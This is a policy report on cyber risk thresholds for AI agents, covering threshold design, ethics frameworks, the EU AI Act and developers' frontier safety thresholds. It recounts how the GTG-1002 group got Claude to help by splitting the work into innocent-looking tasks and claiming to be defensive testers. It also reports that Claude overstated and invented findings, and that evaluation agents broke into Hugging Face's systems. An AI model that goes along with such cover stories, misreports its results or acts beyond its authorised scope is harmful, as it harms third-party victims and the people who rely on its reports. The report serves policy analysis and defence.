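# Cyber-specific risk thresholds in AI regulation

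## What is a security agent, and what is a risk threshold?

A cyber risk threshold is a level, set in advance by a legislator, regulator or developer, at which an AI system that can attack computers becomes subject to a stated duty or restriction. This might mean testing the system, notifying a government, limiting who may use it, or withholding it from sale. The subject has become pressing because AI models connected to the right software can now carry out much of the work of hacking, as well as answer questions about it. Security professionals use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so a rule aimed at attackers' tools can easily restrict defenders' tools too.

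### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion is a series of steps. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under fifteen goals. An attacker begins with reconnaissance, gathering information about the target, and assembles the accounts, servers and tools needed for the operation. The attacker then gets into the network, runs code there and sets up lasting access. Next, the attacker seeks higher permissions, steals passwords, maps the network and moves from machine to machine, while avoiding detection and weakening the defences. Finally, the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying data and sending it out, or disrupting or destroying systems.

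Many of these steps depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Official definitions are broad. The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, adds design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability. An AI system can be good at finding vulnerabilities and poor at exploiting them, or the reverse.

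A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet patched, though the term is used loosely. NIST's entry for *zero day attack* refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability without saying who did not know of it. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three competing meanings, under which the exploit appears before the maker knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows. A flaw that the maker knows of but has not patched is a zero-day if the test is whether a patch exists, but not if the test is whether the maker knows. A statute that uses "discovers zero-days" as its trigger would have to specify which meaning applies.

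### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it instructions, connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names three ingredients in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025): general capability, especially in coding; the ability to run in loops with only occasional human input; and access to tools, which in security work might include network scanners and password crackers. A security agent is an agent built to carry out security tasks over many steps.

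The software around the model, usually called a harness, can be very small. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a 630-line research agent for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The planner keeps a list of tasks and picks the next one. The executor works only on that task, issuing commands on a machine already inside the network, reading the output, correcting its mistakes and returning a summary. The program then discards the executor, and the planner picks another task. Because the agent starts inside the network, it doesn't have to break in. With each of two commercial models, Cochise took over an entire, deliberately weak test network in three out of five runs.

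Happe and Cito attribute the offensive ability to the underlying models because the harness is so minimal. They add that complex early harnesses in their field have given way to simpler ones as models improved. This seems to favour rules about models. But they also cite earlier work in which a more elaborate harness improved smaller models' performance, so a small model that fails a test on its own may pass it inside a well-made agent.

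### One ability, two uses

A hypothetical firm with a dozen employees downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It trains the model a little further on security tasks, writes a harness, and sells the resulting penetration-testing agent to companies that want to attack their own networks. Each customer signs an authorisation and lists the machines the agent may touch. An open-weight model is a natural choice for this product because a customer such as a bank may well not want details of its weaknesses to pass through another company's servers. Happe and Cito report that concerns about data privacy and digital sovereignty are driving the adoption of these models.

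The firm's agent takes much the same steps as an intruder, but it has the owner's permission, which isn't recorded in the model's parameters. The ability is therefore called dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, writes in *The AI Security Landscape* that whether an agent that finds zero-days in critical software benefits or endangers society depends on whether responsible defenders or attackers control it.

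*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need offensive agents. It says that ordinary vulnerability detection finds flaws but struggles to predict how attacks will occur, whereas an agent that imitates attackers can show which flaws they are likely to use. This is a position paper, and its argument depends heavily on the premise that attackers will build such agents anyway. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards can hamper defenders if they block cyber-related requests too aggressively.

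A harness can limit some of the danger by logging every command, blocking those outside the agreed scope and waiting for a person's approval. The small firm would presumably build in all of these controls, since its customers would insist on them. However, another person can download the same model and write a harness without them. The model's developer cannot cut that person off, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

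### The parts of a threshold

Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines them as predefined values above which additional safety measures are deemed necessary. It gives an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A working threshold has five parts, and none of them has been settled yet for the small firm's agent.

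| Part | In aviation | For the small firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | The downloaded model alone, or the model with its harness? |
| The level | One in a billion per flight-hour | How much success, at which tasks, is too much? |
| The evidence required | Empirical data and well-understood failure modes | Whose tests, and on what sort of network? |
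| Who decides | The aviation regulator | The firm, the model's developer or a public body? |
| What follows | More safety measures, then a new estimate | Testing, notification, limits on customers or a ban on sale? |

A rule can also contain more than one level. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such levels, many industries require operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A cyber rule could similarly impose a light duty at a lower level and a heavy one at a higher level.

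The level is fixed beforehand because of incentives. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company that has already spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to argue in hindsight that the model's risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that decisions become more ad hoc without a set threshold.

Writing a good threshold is harder. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say a threshold should be clear, based on evidence and "operationalizable", meaning that someone can apply it to an actual system. The faults they find in existing thresholds include undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", uncertainty over whether the threshold covers a model alone or a model used by a particular kind of user, and the lack of a baseline. A baseline matters because many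 thresholds refer to uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other means available, and the amount of uplift depends on what one counts as available.

### Four kinds of threshold

Thresholds for AI differ mainly in what they measure. A compute threshold counts the operations used to train a model; the EU's AI Act, for instance, sets one at 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training begins, but it is an indirect measure of harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so the small firm's own training would add little to the total. An agent also uses compute when it runs, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute regimes it surveyed imposes a duty based on that use.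 *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that of common business and academic work, and concluded that a threshold low enough to block the campaigns would significantly disrupt the legitimate work.

A capability threshold is set on what a model or agent can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to test than risk, and developers' own safety policies mostly use this kind of threshold. The main weakness is that capabilities reflect little of the context, so the small firm's agent and a criminal's copy of it would score the same. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the system, whether they can get hold of it, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

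People often use "risk threshold" loosely for all of these, but in the strict sense it is a limit on the likelihood and size of harm. Koessler and colleagues describe a possible limit under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a limit addresses what society cares about, and it lets a regulator measure cyberattacks and, for example, biological weapons on the same scale. But the estimates are still highly unreliable, because AI lacks the long records of failure that aviation has, and a company that must stay under a limit has a motive to estimate low.

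An outcome threshold is crossed when a model makes a named harmful scenario achievable, for example the theft of a company's data from a fully patched network with no human involvement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the advantages are that the scenarios are durable and that the approach accommodates dual-use abilities by focusing on what an attacker could bring about. Its weakness is that it depends on which scenarios are listed. Jackson and colleagues worry that focusing on novel, dramatic and improbable scenarios draws attention away from common attacks that AI makes steadily cheaper.

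Koessler and colleagues propose combining several of these. Compute would serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, capability thresholds would trigger safety measures, and risk thresholds would help to decide where to set the capability thresholds. This approach is sensible for large developers but works less well for the small firm. If the model it downloads was small enough to fall below the compute threshold, no one may ever have tested it for the capabilities that matter.

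### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that ran on Claude Code, its coding agent. In its full report that November, Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

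Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data by value. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. They also had to check the results, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up.

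The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools and wrote its own code to connect them to the model. It broke the work into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a genuine cybersecurity firm. This cover story described the small firm's actual business. It would have been very hard to distinguish the firm from the attackers using a rule based only on the tools or on single requests.

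People dispute how much the AI contributed. Anthropic inferred its percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of activity on its own service, and the figure appears to leave out the building of the attack framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest and most human-intensive part. Klein thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without the AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that outsiders had little to verify. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Easterly's objection matters most for a threshold,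 because the AI's share of the work does not measure uplift. A rule based on uplift would need a comparison that Anthropic did not publish.

Later evidence suggests that the campaign was not a one-off. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, the skill of linking many steps together, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, as technical skill used to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted up to August 2026. CyberScoop reports that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

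Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the group's requests passed through its service. Over ten days, the company banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no requests to inspect or accounts to close. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she was surprised that the group used Anthropic's service, because a state-backed group could have been expected to build something in-house.

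## Why do general AI ethics frameworks give no cyber threshold?

Many organisations that build or buy AI follow a general framework for using it responsibly. Four of the best known are the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, NIST's risk management framework and the standard ISO/IEC 42001. None of them gives the small firm with the penetration-testing agent a way to decide whether that agent is too capable to sell.

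### What the four frameworks contain

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, security and safety, and accountability. The security principle comes closest to a cyber limit, stating that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use or under foreseeable misuse. The OECD does not define "unreasonable", and the Recommendation is not legally binding.

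UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily, has ten principles. One of them, "Proportionality and Do No Harm", calls for a risk assessment and measures to "preclude" harm wherever harm to people or society is possible. The same principle calls for methods proportionate to a legitimate aim, so UNESCO can hardly have meant "preclude" literally. A literal reading would set the acceptable level of harm at zero and leave the small firm with nothing to sell, since any tool that can break into a network might hurt someone. Someone therefore has to weigh the harm against the aim, and UNESCO provides no scale for doing so.

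NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risk, for organisations of any size and sector. Its opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST advises organisations to follow any existing law or sector guideline and, where none exists, to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. It also says that development and deployment should cease when risk is "unacceptable", for instance when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but it leaves the organisation to judge when it has reached that point.

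In 2022, the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, commented on the second draft of NIST's framework and asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, wanted federal agencies to adopt the framework, but pointed out that the federal government would then need to define risk tolerance, because NIST had left that to the user (NAIAC, 2023).

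ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to set criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". An auditor can check that the criteria exist and that staff apply them. Two firms with very different criteria could presumably both conform if each had considered its context and legal obligations.

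### An argument for the gap, and its weak points

None of the four frameworks, then, fixes a level of acceptable cyber risk. One explanation is that they were never suited to the job. The argument runs as follows:

1. The principles concern how an AI system treats the people it affects, such as its users and those it makes decisions about.
2. Cyber misuse harms third parties through a system that works as designed.
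3. The principles name values but no quantities.
4. Therefore, the principles cannot determine when a system is too capable to release.

The principles also address harm beyond the people a system deals with. When OECD countries revised their Recommendation in 2024, they added a call for safeguards against "intentional misuse". UNESCO lists dual use among its ethical issues and asks governments to prevent "malicious uses". NIST also considers harm to organisations and society. However, most of the detailed guidance concerns matters such as bias, privacy and explanations for people affected by a decision.

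NIST suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that are trained on personal data or whose outputs affect humans. Systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data may get lower priority. A penetration-testing agent deals almost entirely with other computers, so a hurried compliance officer might rank it near the bottom. NIST does warn that such systems can still have downstream safety consequences, but this initial ranking would be nearly the reverse of what a cyber regulator would want.

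The premise that misused systems are working as designed is mostly right. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did work that it can also do for legitimate customers. But developers also design models to refuse harmful requests, and by that standard an agent that obeys an intruder has failed. The OECD's wording supports this reading because it calls for systems to "function appropriately" even under misuse. The premise is stronger for open-weight models, because a new owner can remove a model's refusals, and the altered model then works as that owner designed it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of security threats from generative AI, reports that fairly light fine-tuning can weaken or remove refusals and that the resulting variants circulate in underground communities.

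Some cyber harm comes from malfunction. For example, an agent might act outside its agreed scope and damage a third party's server. General frameworks handle that case reasonably well. The OECD principles call for mechanisms to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

The third premise holds for all four frameworks, but it doesn't support the conclusion by itself, because a limit doesn't have to be a number. UNESCO's member states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and neither ban includes a number. A statement of principles can therefore set a firm limit when its drafters agree on one. But both bans apply to uses of AI. The cyber equivalent would ban using AI to break into computers without permission, which is already a crime in many countries. It wouldn't settle how capable a model a company may release to people it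 knows nothing about.

"Cannot" is therefore too strong a conclusion. The principles give organisations a reason to think about misuse, but no way to work out how much capability is too much.

### The penetration-testing agent under four principles

For example, suppose the small firm with the agent takes fairness, transparency, accountability and human oversight seriously, and someone else then downloads the same open-weight model and builds a harness for it.

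| Principle | What the firm does | What changes when an intruder runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Its agent ranks machines by weakness and makes no decisions about people | Very little; the agent still makes no decisions about people |
| Transparency | It tells customers which model it uses and what the agent can't do, and hands over a full log of commands | The intruder keeps no log and tells the victim nothing |
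| Accountability | A named engineer answers for each test under a signed contract | Investigators may never find out who ran the agent |
| Human oversight | A person approves each exploit before the agent runs it | A person may still approve each exploit, with theft as the purpose |

The firm passes every row, but the rows assess its own conduct, and the hacking ability lies largely in a model that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues note that a cloud provider's refusal rules and terms of service do not apply to a local copy.

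Human oversight is the most awkward of the four because the GTG-1002 campaign had it, with operators approving the main steps. Oversight helps the victim only if the overseer wants to protect the victim. Transparency can increase the danger, since attackers could use a good published harness instead of writing their own. UNESCO allows for this by letting organisations balance transparency against safety and security.

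This test leaves out security, the principle that matters here. Misuse of a hacking agent is highly foreseeable, so the agent might well fail the OECD's security principle. But to apply that principle, the firm would have to decide whether the risk was "unreasonable". The model was already available to everyone, and the firm has added a harness and a little training. Whether the added risk is unreasonable depends on how much uplift those additions give an attacker and on how much uplift is too much, and the frameworks give no threshold for the latter.

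### The EU AI Act's high-risk categories

The EU's AI Act is binding law backed by fines, so it is a stronger test of whether general rules can cover a security agent. Many of its detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or is itself such a product. It can also qualify if the Act lists its use as high-risk. The listed uses do not include penetration testing and fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

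The critical infrastructure category covers AI systems only if they are intended as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It looks like the best fit for the small firm's agent, which would be attacking systems that public health depends on if a water company hired the firm. But Recital 55, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the class of safety components. Recitals do not create duties, though courts use them to interpret the articles.

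The exclusion has some logic, because the drafters were concerned with equipment whose failure could directly endanger people, such as the recital's examples of water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It also spares defenders considerable paperwork. But it means that a pressure monitor can be high-risk while an agent capable of taking over the network around it is not, at least under this provision. Because the exclusion covers only components used "solely" for cybersecurity, it would not apply to one that both defended the network and controlled the pumps.

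Even if the agent did count as high-risk, Article 15 of the Act, which covers cybersecurity, would not limit what it could attack. The article requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or performance, for example by tampering with training data or feeding them deceptive inputs. A system could meet all of these requirements and still be very good at hacking others.

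Article 9 is more relevant. It requires providers of high-risk systems to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". This is the same structure as in the NIST and ISO texts, but it is legally binding. The provider must judge what is acceptable, and the article sets no threshold for offensive cyber ability. The Act addresses that ability in its separate rules for general-purpose models.

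### Can standards fill the gap?

People who write principles usually state an aim and expect standards and sector rules to supply the detail. This can work, as it does in aviation, where US regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and the regulator's guidance gives the one-in-a-billion figure. On this view, the OECD principles contain no cyber threshold because that level of detail belongs in standards and sector rules.

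The general frameworks leave detailed standards to others. UNESCO asks governments and international bodies to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can determine compliance objectively. The OECD calls for global technical standards and internationally comparable indicators. NIST defers to sector guidelines where they exist. It also concedes that a framework like its own may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts, because nobody has fully worked out how to specify a tolerance for AI risk. Offensive cyber capability seems to be one of those contexts.

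The reply correctly describes how the system is supposed to work, but it answers the complaint only if someone has written the missing detail. The attempts made in 2025 and 2026 mostly address other problems.

NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile links AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to protecting an organisation's computers. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that "thwarting" here means building resilience, such as training staff to cope with more convincing phishing messages, rather than limiting attackers' tools. *AI Meets NIST CSF 2.0*, a summary by the security consultancy Tevora,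 says the profile is for organisations that use AI-enabled systems. A bank could use it to prepare for the small firm's agent in the wrong hands, but the firm would find it much less useful for deciding whether to release the agent.

In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. It gives developers and evaluators a common vocabulary, which later standards will need. Like Article 15, however, it does not cover attacks that an AI system itself carries out.

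Researchers have also tried to add the numbers that general frameworks lack. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) of IBM argue that NIST's framework is too general for agents and has no operational metrics for matters such as safe tool use. They propose listing everything an agent can do, matching each ability to a risk, and restricting the agent with sandboxes, coded policies and human approval. Before deployment, testers run the agent through a set of scenarios and record results such as how quickly the controls detect a problem and whether they contain it. These results feed into a "Risk Coverage Score".

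That is more concrete than anything in the four frameworks, and the small firm could learn from it. But the score measures controls, so a very capable agent with excellent controls could outscore a weak one with poor controls. That makes sense for judging whether the firm has its own agent under control, but it would be a misleading guide to release because an intruder would remove the controls and keep the capability.

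*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) matches types of agent to the tasks in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and sets out three levels of autonomy: assisted, augmented and fully autonomous. An organisation moves up as its security practices mature. The levels help a defender decide how much work to hand over to its own agent, but they don't define how much danger to others is acceptable. Malatji notes that nobody has yet tested the framework in a live environment.

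The formal standards have changed less. In March 2026, the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard "without any modification", so it still leaves risk criteria to each organisation. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor to its own framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"), with the same four functions. Version 1.0 does not prescribe risk tolerance, though the final text of 2.0 could change this. Until a standards body or regulator sets a level, NIST's existing advice leaves that decision to the organisation that built the system, even for the most capable models.

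## What cyber thresholds have AI developers set?

By January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had each published a frontier safety framework that covered cyberattacks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reproduces the six developers' cyber thresholds side by side.

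Jackson and colleagues surveyed the field that month and found that other developers had made less progress. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but specified no threshold, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", and Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release open-weight models, so the small firm with the penetration-testing agent could easily have built its product on a model whose developer had never set a threshold.

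### The thresholds in parts

The table divides each threshold, as worded in January 2026, into five parts. A dash marks a missing part. The table also includes an older threshold from Magic, a small developer of coding models, because Magic is one of the few companies to have used a number in a threshold.

| Developer and level | Attacker's skill | Amount of uplift | Automation | Target's defences | Severity |
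|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | – | "Removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations | "Operationally relevant" flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | – | – | No human help, or only a high-level goal | "Hardened" | Exploits "of all severity levels" in critical systems |
| Anthropic | – | "Significantly enhance or automate" | One of two routes | – | "Sophisticated destructive" attacks |
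| Google DeepMind | – | "Sufficient" | – | – | Added expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | – | – | End to end | Fully patched, with multi-factor login | Compromise of a corporate-scale network |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | – | – | Finding and exploiting zero-days before defenders can patch | Popular software built to best practice | "Critical" flaws |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium | "Meaningful" | – | – | "Highly disruptive or destructive" attacks |
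| Microsoft, Critical | Low, or expert with ample resources | "Meaningful" for the low-skilled | – | "Hardened", for the expert | "Major" flaws, or novel strategies |
| Amazon | Moderate | "Material", beyond public research and tools | Developing and using exploits | – | "High-value" flaws |
| Magic | Expert, or talented undergraduate | Tenfold fall in cost, for the expert | – | – | New zero-days, or breaking critical infrastructure |

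Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold in the strict sense, because it refers to expected harm, but it also gives testers the least guidance. They would have to estimate how many attacks the model would add and how much harm each would cause, then decide whether the total was "severe".

Meta's thresholds are based on outcomes and are much more concrete. Meta describes a scenario for each outcome. For zero-days, the model must find and exploit flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more on average, and do so quickly or for much less than black-market services cost. Meta's third cyber outcome is widespread economic damage from automated scams, which may not involve hacking.

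A model meets Magic's numerical threshold if it cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less. For example, if an expert would normally spend $500,000 to find a certain kind of zero-day, the model meets the threshold when the total cost, including the cost of running the model, falls to $50,000. An evaluator could test this only with a reliable figure for the original cost, but attackers don't disclose what they spend, and the original cost falls as other AI tools spread. The policy also has a second test, which is whether an undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of compute has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but it doesn't put a number on that chance.

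### Uplift and autonomy

The Frontier Model Forum finds two core thresholds among the various ones developers have set. One is uplift to non-experts, where a model significantly helps people with little cyber expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, which increases the number of people who can attack. The other is autonomous attack, where an AI system carries out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. The attacker's working hours are then no longer a limit, since an agent can run continuously against many targets at once.

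The uplift and autonomy thresholds overlap. An agent that needs no human help would probably cross both, because a novice could give it a goal as easily as an expert could. A model might cross only the uplift threshold, though, if it can teach novices well but can't complete a long operation on its own.

The Forum calls this convergence an emerging consensus, but the developers' wordings match it only loosely. Of the six large developers, only Microsoft names a low-skilled attacker. Amazon's attacker has an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive work, which is more than a beginner has. OpenAI and Meta specify no skill level in the threshold itself. The Forum also concedes that frameworks generally include little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. A state-sponsored group of this kind ran the GTG-1002 campaign.

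The Forum also leaves open whether to count uplift per attacker or across a whole population. A model that makes ten thousand novices slightly better at phishing might do more damage than one that turns a single novice into an expert. Most of the wordings in the table seem to describe uplift to a single attacker.

### Words without a fixed meaning

"Significant", "meaningful", "material" and "sufficient" all describe an amount of uplift, but none of the six developers' thresholds specifies the amount. Suppose a model is tested against Microsoft's High level by asking 40 novices to disrupt a simulated power company. Two of the 20 novices with only a search engine succeed, compared with six of the 20 who also have the model. Two evaluators could disagree about this result without either making a mistake. One might report meaningful uplift because the model tripled the success rate. The other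 might report no meaningful uplift to highly disruptive attacks because 14 of the 20 novices with the model still failed and the network was running old software.

The choice of baseline makes this worse. If the comparison group had used last year's open-weight model instead of a search engine, perhaps five would have succeeded and the new model would have added almost nothing. Jackson and colleagues object that many frameworks compare new models with existing AI, so each release looks like a small step from the last and dangerous ability gradually becomes normal. Amazon's baseline of "publicly available research or tools" seems open to this objection, because the small firm's agent would become part of the baseline as soon as the firm published it.

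A fixed baseline date would solve the problem, and OpenAI already uses one for biological and chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the EU, defines the middle tier for these weapons by comparing assistance with the tools available in 2021. The cyber tiers contain no such date and no numbers, although OpenAI describes them as "measurable thresholds".

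"Hardened" is just as vague. The Forum reports limited agreement on what counts as best security practice, and practice changes as vendors patch their products. A network might count as hardened if its software is up to date, if it has monitoring and staff who respond to alarms, or only if it has both.

Jackson and colleagues also criticise the thresholds for treating any model above the line as risky and any model below it as safe. They would prefer to work with probabilities, as risk managers in other fields do, by estimating the likelihood of harm and updating it as evidence arrives. This is a fair criticism of how developers assess models, but less so of thresholds themselves, because a regulator with a good probability estimate would still need to choose the level at which a duty applies.

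Developers leave room for judgement because test results can be inconclusive. The Forum says that no single evaluation is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. OpenAI says that its tests measure proxies, and that a one-off test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because a better harness may later reveal more. Some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but cannot prove that it has reached one. OpenAI therefore makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

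These are good reasons not to tie a threshold to one benchmark score, but they aren't reasons to leave its terms undefined. A developer could define "hardened target" and still weigh several kinds of evidence about whether a model can break into one.

### GPT-5.3-Codex reaches "High"

OpenAI's levels have had the most public use. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

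In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In this kind of exercise, the solver must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string.

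OpenAI gave the first High cyber rating on 5 February 2026, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company reached it. OpenAI examined past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It then tested exploit discovery with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, end-to-end attack with a simulated network called Cyber Range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.

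OpenAI treats success on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because each is easier than real life in some way. For example, Cyber Range has no defenders trying to stop the intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

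The improvement that led OpenAI to treat the new model as High may have been small. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it lacked consistency. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges, and the new one scored 90% on CVE-Bench against 87% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three attempts. Small differences will decide some cases near any threshold, and OpenAI was probably right to err on the side of caution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in public, writing that the model "hits 'high'" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

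A dispute followed over what the rating required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a High model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted to Fortune (2026) that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's system card to clarify what it meant. The consequences of crossing a threshold can therefore be as unclear as the threshold itself, and in this case OpenAI interpreted its own rule just as the rule began to constrain it.

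The High rating soon became common. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had given it to all three models in a new family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

To rule out that Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI ran it for days at a time against widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributed this failure mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue.

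The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Sol and found that its success depended on the target. Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in seven of ten attempts. On a second network of similar overall difficulty, with antivirus software on every machine and old protocols switched off, it never completed the attack, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. Evaluators who each tested Sol on only one of these networks could therefore disagree about whether it automates end-to-end attacks.

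Later that month, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At that point OpenAI had rated no model above High, and safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have crossed its own red lines. The break-in is good evidence that agents can do real damage outside a test. It is less clear whether it met the definition of Critical, which depends on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and how new the agents' strategy was.

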